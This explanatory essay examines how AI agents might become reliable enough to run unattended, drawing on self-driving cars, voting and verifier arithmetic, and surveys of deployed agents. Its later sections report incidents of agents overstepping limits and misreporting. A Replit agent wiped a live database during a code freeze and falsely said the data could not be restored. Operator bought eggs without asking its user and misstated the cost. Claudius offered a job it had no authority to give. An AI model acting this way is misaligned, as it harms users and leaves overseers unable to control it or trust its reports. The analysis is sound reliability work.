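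Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was the second time in 2026 that it had stopped them in California. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Waymo said that the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a fix, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

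These repeats bear on the dispute over how far a fix for one kind of case carries over to similar ones. Most adults know what a row of cones across a lane means, even on a road they have never seen. Waymo's first attempted fixes didn't give its cars that understanding, which is what people who expect an endless list of fixes would predict.

A large fleet also meets odd situations more often than any person does. Something a driver sees once in 700,000 miles, roughly a lifetime of driving, would have come up nearly 400 times in Waymo's 271 million miles. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands.

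### Tesla's route

Waymo started with driverless cars in small areas, then expanded to larger ones. Tesla started by selling owners a system that works on most roads but requires them to keep watching, and is now trying to remove the need for supervision. Its cars rely mainly on cameras, while Waymo's use a wider range of sensors. Karpathy thinks Tesla's approach will scale better, though he helped build it.

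Tesla's driverless service is much newer. On 3 September 2026, the company began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, the regulator began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The evidence in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) is three videos, with no reported crashes.

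The supervised system has a longer record, but it is hard to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report on US crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly on, which doesn't show that the system was to blame. Tesla says its Full Self-Driving software has a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, disputes Tesla's methods in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026 and says crashes are rising faster than miles driven. Some of that rise may come from a shift towards city driving, which is harder and grew from 36% to 42% of the miles.

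Neither figure shows how well the software would drive alone, because both measure it together with an owner who may or may not be paying attention. A company whose clerks approve every refund would have the same trouble judging how well its AI agent would do without them.

### What made driverless rides possible

Waymo narrowed the driving task and supported the software with detailed maps and several kinds of sensors. The cars stay inside areas the company has already mapped, including the positions of lanes and traffic lights. They carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors fail in different conditions, so one can often detect what another misses. It is harder to get this kind of backup from two AI agents built on the same model.

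Engineers also use simulation to replay situations that a car handled badly, vary the details, and check a new version of the software against thousands of old problems before it reaches the road.

Waymo releases its robotaxi service in stages, starting with closed courses and limited tests on public roads. In September 2026 it gradually opened rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it expanded its coverage by nearly 250 square miles across five areas where it already operated (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

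When a car can't determine how to proceed, it can stop and request help from a person. If a delivery van blocks the street, for example, a remote worker can look at the scene, choose a lane or draw a path, and leave the driving to the car. This works only if the car detects that it needs help. On the closed freeway lanes, the cars apparently didn't detect that they needed it, just as the refund agent overlooks a gift. Stopping to request help is also much more dangerous on a freeway than on a side street.

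Machine learning has improved how self-driving cars drive. Waymo's cars record how thousands of other drivers behave, and its models learn from those examples. In a 2021 talk, Drago Anguelov, a research leader at the company, said handling cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem, so Waymo combined learned models with knowledge supplied by engineers. It has since turned to larger models, partly hoping that broader knowledge will help with rare cases.

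Waymo's software is not generally intelligent, but it can get help from remote workers. This shows that software can do without general intelligence if people can help with the small share of cases that need it.

### The case that driving is still unsolved

In the 2025 interview, Karpathy said that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He would consider it done only when people no longer need a driving licence. Engineers distinguish between Level 4, in which a car needs no driver within set areas and conditions, and Level 5, in which it can go anywhere a person could drive. Waymo has reached Level 4, but nobody has reached Level 5. Level 4 corresponds roughly to claim A, about products with a bounded job, and Level 5 to claim B, about an assistant that takes any chore.

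Most companies that tried to build a lasting business on Level 4 driving didn't succeed. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Argo AI shut down, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, although investors had once valued Cruise at $30 billion. Waymo had patience and a very rich parent company, so its success is a poor guide to the odds for an ordinary project.

Sceptics also point to the size of Waymo's fleet. In 2018 the company announced deals for up to 82,000 cars, but in August 2025 it had only about 2,000. The sceptics suspect that each new district needs too much special engineering for the approach to spread widely. Since then the fleet has more than doubled, which weakens their argument. Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). It hasn't built those cars yet, but it could hardly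 plan for that many if it still had to tune its system by hand for every street.

Cost is a separate objection. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger. Empty miles don't mean the car drives badly. They are expensive, though, whereas an idle software agent costs almost nothing.

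The dependence on remote staff matters more for office software. Karpathy suspected that these staff were more involved than riders realise, though he said he didn't know how Waymo's system worked. Stumpf notes that a bigger fleet will need more of them. The labour saved depends on how many cars each person can look after. If one worker can handle fifty cars, the company has removed 98% of the driving labour, but if one can handle only two, it has removed half.

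### What carries over to office software

Learning from logs carries over well from self-driving to other software. A shop can save every letter its agent got wrong, fix the cause and run all the saved letters through each new version. To avoid something like the school bus problem, the shop should require a fix for gift returns to pass on hundreds of gift letters with different wording and circumstances, then watch whether real mistakes stop.

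Developers can also limit software to certain tasks, as self-driving companies limit their cars to certain areas, and tighten those limits when something goes wrong. When its cars had problems on freeways, Waymo took them off freeways and kept them running on city streets. A shop could likewise stop its agent from handling gift returns but still let it handle returns of cracked kettles. Several software products already work within such narrow limits.

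Office software also has some large advantages over driving. The first is that its mistakes usually do much less harm. Human drivers in Waymo's areas go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes, so a car has to get well over 99.999% of miles right to match them. The shop with $200 mistakes breaks even at 97.5% accuracy. If Karpathy is right that each added nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, many office products need much less work than self-driving cars to become dependable.

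Software is also easier to change and copy than a car. Karpathy granted that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". A company can start another copy of an agent without building another car.

Patel suggested a further advantage. Self-driving developers spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who is waving traffic down the road. Language models already have much of this, so adapting one to a new job might be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city than starting from scratch. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thought the models still had many gaps. Two months later he was doing most of his own coding with agents, which fits Patel's view better, at least for programming.

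Other differences make office software harder. Driving is the same task every day, and traffic rules change slowly, while a shop can rewrite its returns policy overnight. A car's sensors will usually register a collision, whereas a wrong refund may leave no sign of the error. People also behave differently around machines. Protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and some customers will look for the wording that gets an agent to pay out.

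Agents also reach rare errors sooner than people do, because they handle more work each day. If a clerk needs five minutes per refund request, an agent that handles 3,000 a day does 250 hours of a clerk's work. At the same error rate, a mistake that a clerk would make once in seven years would happen about every seven weeks. Most office mistakes do little harm, but Karpathy warned that the harm from the worst software mistakes has almost no upper limit. A single bug could leak the personal details of millions of people.

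Driving is only one of the thousands of things people do, as Karpathy pointed out, and this is the greatest difference between a self-driving car and an assistant that takes any chore. A developer could release such an assistant one kind of chore at a time, as Waymo adds cities. But a car has to do the same task in Denver as in Phoenix, while an assistant that can handle refunds may have learned very little about disputing a hospital bill.

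## How far can repetition and checking make an unreliable model dependable?

Waymo's cars carry several kinds of sensor so that one can detect what another misses. Developers of office software can add similar backup without improving the AI model. They can run the model several times and compare the answers, check its output, divide a job into small steps, or pass doubtful cases to a person. These methods can make random errors extremely rare, but they are much less effective against errors the model makes every time.

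### Voting

Suppose a model gets each case right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent. If it makes three attempts and the majority answer wins, the result is right when at least two attempts are right:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

Five votes give 99.1% accuracy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that an early version of this voting method, called self-consistency, raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. The gain shrinks as the model becomes more accurate on a single attempt.

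Now suppose half the errors come from 5% of cases, which the model gets wrong on every attempt. A single attempt is still right 90% of the time, but voting improves accuracy much less.

| Attempts | All errors independent | Every attempt fails on the same 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 95% |

Voting can also lower accuracy. If there are two possible answers and the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, three votes reduce its accuracy on that case to 35%, and a large number of votes reduces it almost to zero.

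The online shop's agent gets one refund request in thirty wrong. If its errors were all random, running it three times and taking the majority answer would cut them to about one in 300 requests. If half of the errors came from letters that the agent always misreads, the same method would cut the total only to one in 57. The second figure is probably more realistic, because many of a model's errors are systematic.

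The attempts also have to be drafts that take effect only after they have been compared. A shop can easily have a model decide on a refund three times before sending any money. This is harder for an assistant that runs errands, because some of its actions, such as phoning a restaurant, take effect on the first attempt.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which limits how much combining their answers helps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked a panel of nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of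 questions, the best model beat the panel.

If the errors of *N* voters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the vote carries about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the reason. As voters join, the variance of their average falls towards *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ* instead of zero, where *p* is each voter's accuracy.

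Kohli's models are now old, and the test deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so the problem could be milder for refunds. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a benchmark of legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

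*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses *β* for the share of cases that every model gets wrong. A method that only chooses among the models' answers can't be right more than 1 − *β* of the time. Across 67 models, *β* was 5.2% on competition maths problems and 12.7% on science questions without multiple-choice options. The maths figure rests on only 17 of 330 problems, and a problem with a faulty answer key would look the same as one that is too hard.

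The average correlation between models doesn't determine *β*. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If they all miss question 1 and each misses a different second question, every pair shares one mistake and *β* is 25%. If one model misses questions 1 and 2, another misses 1 and 3, and the last misses 2 and 3, every pair still shares one mistake, but *β* is zero. Even then, a majority vote would get three of the four questions wrong, so someone has to know which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four ways of predicting the best model for each question, and the most successful captured only 9% of the possible gain. One method was to ask GPT-5-mini to choose, and it chose the same model every time.

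A shop could also require two models to agree before it pays. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will be wrong. When each has the same error rate *e*, it simplifies to

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

If two models each get one request in 30 wrong and their errors are uncorrelated, both would be wrong on one request in 900. A correlation of 0.3 would raise that to one in 93.

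Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. In one comparison, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and another way of reading the models' judgements showed no improvement. The benefit should be larger for the shop, because at low error rates nearly all joint errors come from the correlation. The same drop in correlation would reduce the shop's joint errors from one in 79 to one in 105, which is a worthwhile gain but still far from one in 900.

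### Checking

A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones, leaving 72. If it also accepts 5% of the 20 wrong ones, which is one output, then 72 of the 73 accepted outputs are right, or 98.6%. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, only 72 of the 82 accepted outputs are right, or 88%.

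In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *r* the share of right outputs the verifier rejects, and *f* the share of wrong outputs it accepts, then the share of accepted outputs that are right is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A verifier's approval multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − *r*)/*f*. The shop's agent starts at 29 to 1, so it needs a factor of about 34 to reach 999 to 1. A verifier that rejects 10% of the right refunds would therefore have to catch more than 97% of the wrong ones.

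Language models often fall well short of that. An AI judge that Ye and colleagues tested missed 44% of the safety violations that their full grading system caught, a slightly higher miss rate than people had when looking for errors in Panko's spreadsheet experiments. The judge missed only 13% of the cases where an agent had failed to recover from a tool fault. If a verifier missed 44% of refund errors and rejected 10% of the right refunds, it would cut the shop's errors from one in 30 to about one in 60. If it missed 13%, it would cut them to one in 200. A verifier built on the same model as the agent could do worse than either, since it may misread the same letters.

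Developers often let a model retry until a verifier accepts an answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that retrying can't overcome a faulty verifier. More attempts don't reduce the chance that the verifier will accept a given wrong answer, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power developers use.

Retries do the most harm on hard cases. Suppose the agent handles a confusing letter correctly only 1% of the time, and the verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. With one attempt, the chance that a wrong refund goes out is about 5%, and the verifier will probably send the letter to staff. With up to twenty attempts, the chance of a wrong refund rises to about 59%. The shop should therefore limit the number of retries, even if they cost almost nothing.

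### Splitting a job into a million steps

Voting works better on small steps than on whole jobs, because two attempts at a long job will rarely agree in every detail. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution failed beyond about six disks.

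MAKER used a small, cheap OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, and called it separately for every move. Each call contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Each call left out the rest of the record, so old mistakes and irrelevant details in it couldn't affect the reply.

For each move, the system collected votes until one answer was three ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and its errors are all the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

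1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*),

where *k* is the required lead. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With a lead of two, each vote fails about once in a million, and the whole run has a 35% chance of being perfect. With a lead of three, each vote fails about once in a billion, and the chance rises to 99.9%.

MAKER also discarded replies that were suspiciously long or in the wrong format, then asked again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The discarded replies were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

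The run finished without an error. Most moves needed only three votes, so the run cost about three times as much as a single pass. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks cost only slightly more per step. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using gpt-4.1-mini saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps. Together these determine every move, so a few lines of ordinary code could solve the puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. In an early extension, agents also divided up the problem themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. It is still unclear which important problems people or models can divide into such clear steps.

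A refund has known steps, and ordinary code can do many of them, so the hardest step left for the model is reading the letter. If the model usually misreads a particular letter, neither voting nor splitting the step further will fix that. An open-ended assistant also has to work out the steps for each new chore, and a bad plan can ruin the result even if every step is carried out perfectly.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* warns that apparently harmless errors in a step-by-step verifier can grow into serious failures as a model builds its answer.

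### When the verifier is never wrong

If a verifier never accepts a wrong output, *f* is zero and every accepted output is right, however rarely the model succeeds. A less reliable model only makes the search longer and more expensive.

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found a proof in 88 hours, after sending 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. The agents could make any number of mistakes along the way, because the final proof could be checked without trusting them.

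The programmer Simon Willison notes that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement Lean checked means the same as the question mathematicians wanted to answer.

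In mathematics, that is usually a small part of the work. In everyday chores, working out what somebody wants can be most of it.

| Chore | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The order exists, the amount matches the item, and nobody has already refunded it | Whether this is the item the customer meant |
| Staff rota | Every shift has enough people, and nobody works two at once | Whether someone forgot to mention a wedding |
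| Bookkeeping | The entries add up to the bank balance | Whether a dinner was a business expense |
| Flight booking | The date and price are within the limits, and the airline has confirmed | Whether the traveller would rather leave later |
| Small program | It passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |

Partial checks are still worth having, because a program can catch many wrong amounts. But if perfect rules covered 40% of the shop's errors, and the rest came from misread letters, the error rate would fall only from one in 30 to one in 49.

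The shop could ask the customer to check the rest. A message such as "Shall we refund the blue kettle for $40?" would catch many misreadings before the shop sends any money. It wouldn't stop a customer who is trying to cheat, and people tend to approve such messages without reading them.

An assistant that takes on any chore would need new checks for almost every kind of request. The model could write them itself, but if it has misunderstood the request, its checks may contain the same misunderstanding.

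### Handing over doubtful cases

An agent can also abstain from the cases where it is least confident and leave them to staff. The table shows how the error rate on the remaining cases depends on the agent's discrimination score and on how many cases staff take, again assuming that its confidence scores follow bell curves.

| Discrimination score | Error rate if staff take 10% | If staff take 30% | If staff take 50% |
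|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.004% |

With a score of 0.75, about the best average in the Princeton study, giving staff half of the work still leaves the error rate at more than a third of its original level. Giving them a tenth of the work removes nearly all the errors if the score is 0.99.

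Disagreement among models can show which answers to doubt. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% overall. A system that answered only when they were unanimous would cut its error rate from 28% to 9%, but it would leave two-thirds of the items unanswered. If the judges' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

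Choosing models that fail in different ways can turn some wrong answers into abstentions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered. A shop might welcome that trade, since a clerk can handle an unanswered request in a few minutes, while a wrong refund costs $200.

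Developers can train a separate program to spot errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues built one that read the models' internal activity, and it reached a discrimination score of 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on. On unfamiliar datasets, its score fell to 0.64–0.66. This is a serious weakness for unsupervised use, because warnings matter most when requests are unusual.

A shop can combine all these methods. Suppose three votes cut its error rate from 3.3% to 1.75%, and fixed rules catch 40% of the remaining errors. If staff then take the 30% of requests with the lowest confidence, and discrimination is 0.75, the error rate on the rest is about 0.5%. That is below the 2.5% limit for $200 mistakes, but five times the limit for $5,000 mistakes. The 0.5% estimate is probably too low, because the methods overlap. Voting mostly removes errors that the agent makes only some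 of the time and leaves the consistent ones, which are less likely to show up as low confidence.

### Agents in teams check less

Adding more agents can also weaken checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The single agent and the team each had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

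With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. However, on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

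Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results less well.

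Some of the gap reflects a different compromise rather than more mistakes, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. The study covers only Anthropic's models, but it gives reason not to assume that a second or third agent will catch what the first one misses. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, let it change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

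MAKER avoided this problem because each of its steps had a known purpose and ordinary code counted the votes. A refund desk run by several agents could go wrong more easily, because one agent might write a letter promising a payment that another declines to send, with neither comparing the two. The shop should give a single agent, or preferably a fixed program, the job of checking that the letter, the payment and the order match.

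### What repetition costs

Three attempts use about three times as much computing power as one, but they needn't take longer, because they can run at the same time. For refunds, the extra cost hardly matters. If each attempt costs five cents, two more add ten cents per request. If they cut the rate of $200 mistakes from 3.3% to 1.75%, they save an average of about $3 per request.

Repetition is also getting cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, three attempts would cost as much in five months as one does today, and a hundred attempts would in less than two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites estimates of about 3-fold to 24-fold for two maths benchmarks. Even at 5-fold, three attempts would cost as much in about eight months as one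 does today.

Cheaper attempts make it practical to take a vote among several attempts at every step of a long job, or to keep trying until a strict verifier accepts an answer. They don't reduce the cost of a clerk's time, so the cases an agent can't settle by itself will account for a growing share of the total cost.

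## Which products already run unattended, and how were they limited?

Most companies with working AI agents still have people check at least some of the output. Companies that let an agent act alone usually limit it to simple cases or to places where a mistake can do little damage. This somewhat supports claim A, about products with a bounded job, but there is little independent evidence on how often unattended agents go wrong.

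### What companies have deployed

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, both conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Some had only hundreds of users, while a few had more than a million a day.

About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes can't do real damage.

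The teams told the researchers that they had deliberately limited the number of steps, partly because agents' plans varied so much from run to run. A low step count can also mean that the job is short, since a refund takes only a few steps.

Of the 31 respondents who said how they checked their agents' work, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used another language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. The sample is small and the question also covered checks during development, so the answers don't show that a person reads every output in three-quarters of products. About half of the agents served the company's own employees, who are well placed to notice mistakes. Even agents for outside customers typically assisted an expert who made the final check.

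Reliability was the biggest development problem, and the teams dealt with it mainly by restricting the agent rather than improving the model. Fourteen of the 20 teams used commercial models without further training. Switching to a better model could even make an agent worse, because the instructions and software around the old model had been tuned to its behavior. Some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside its replacement.

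The survey relied heavily on the researchers' professional networks, and models have improved a lot since 2025. The survey is therefore better evidence of how developers get a product to work than of how many agents run unattended today.

*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, November 2026) reviewed agents at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and found that they also generally worked within clear boundaries, especially where mistakes had consequences. Lorica warns that most of the published figures come from vendors or the companies themselves. For example, Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, reports that an agent cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds in an internal benchmark, but the time saving doesn't show how often the diagnosis was right. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, however, found that 88% of its trial AI projects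 had never reached widespread use.

### Who checks the work, and when

Some companies have people check everything their agents produce. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the electricity grid, but engineers review the results and make the decisions. According to Lorica, DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed used an agent to recommend fixes for faults in live computer systems, and an engineer then carried out the fixes. Products like these can save a lot of work, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could be left alone.

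Other companies check a sample of responses. Two of the interviewed teams had a second language model score its confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random share of the rest. One of these agents helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The random checks matter here because the effects of a mistake show up late, as a financial loss or a delayed approval.

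At Lyft, the ride-hailing company, AI agents handle relatively simple customer support issues, while staff take anything that involves fraud or safety. Lyft also evaluates records of what the agents did, using automated assessments and separate tests.

Sampling measures the error rate but prevents few errors. The online shop's agent gets one request in thirty wrong. If the shop checked 60 of its 3,000 daily requests at random, it would find about two mistakes a day and miss about 98. After a month it would know that the error rate was between roughly 2.5% and 4.2%, which is enough to decide whether to keep using the agent. But if the rate fell to one in 1,000, the sample would contain only about two mistakes a month, and the shop could easily fail to notice if the rate then doubled.

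New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check local rules, and its mistakes came to light only when outsiders looked for them. In 2024, reporters found that it confidently gave illegal advice, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a city law had forbidden since 2020. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and it failed to state the minimum wage correctly.

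THE CITY (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The warning protected the city more than the users, who had come to learn what the law required. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

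Waiting for complaints works only if people can tell when they have received a wrong answer. A customer who is refunded too little will probably write in, but a café owner who is wrongly told that it is fine to refuse cash has no reason to complain until an inspector visits.

### An agent that ran a small shop

In a more ambitious test in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service, while people did the physical work.

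In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. It gave discounts to customers who argued, and for a while asked people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

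Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost. Claudius had a customer database and could take payment before placing an order. New instructions told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed, we can't tell from the trial which change helped most, though Anthropic lists compulsory procedures such as these checks among the most effective.

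Adding a second agent as a manager was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. An agent that handled only custom merchandise did better, probably in part because its job was clearly separate.

Claudius still made odd mistakes when customers tried something new. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. It offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee had become the shop's chief executive.

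Many of these customers were Anthropic employees trying to trick Claudius, so an ordinary office might have had less trouble. The models it ran on are also far behind those of late 2026. But Claudius never ran the shop unattended, even in the second phase. It had no access to a payment system for buying stock, so a person had to approve every purchase.

### Two actions that nobody approved

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had frozen the project, so nothing was supposed to change. The agent still ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered it himself.

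The freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's access to the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data, and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. The separation matters most, because it should hold even if the agent ignores an instruction.

Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, bought groceries without asking its user, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The columnist Geoffrey Fowler had asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and had logged it in to grocery services where his credit cards were saved. Operator bought eggs for $13.19 on Instacart. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, which Operator reported as $19.68. Fowler found out from an alert from his card company.

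OpenAI designed Operator to ask before any purchase. The company told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" didn't, and that it would improve the detection of ambiguous situations. This suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model recognising when to ask. AARP, a US organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT's later agent mode asks before making purchases and is trained to refuse bank transfers. Such training helps, but it is safer not to give the agent access to a bank account.

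### What each limit costs

The simplest protection is to give an agent only the access its job requires. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team that let its agent write bug reports but not change the live system, and another that gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. A refund agent could be allowed to send money only to the card used for the original order. Someone else then has to do whatever the agent can't. For example, a clerk would have to handle the refund if the customer's card had expired, and an engineer would have to fix any bug that the agent can only report.

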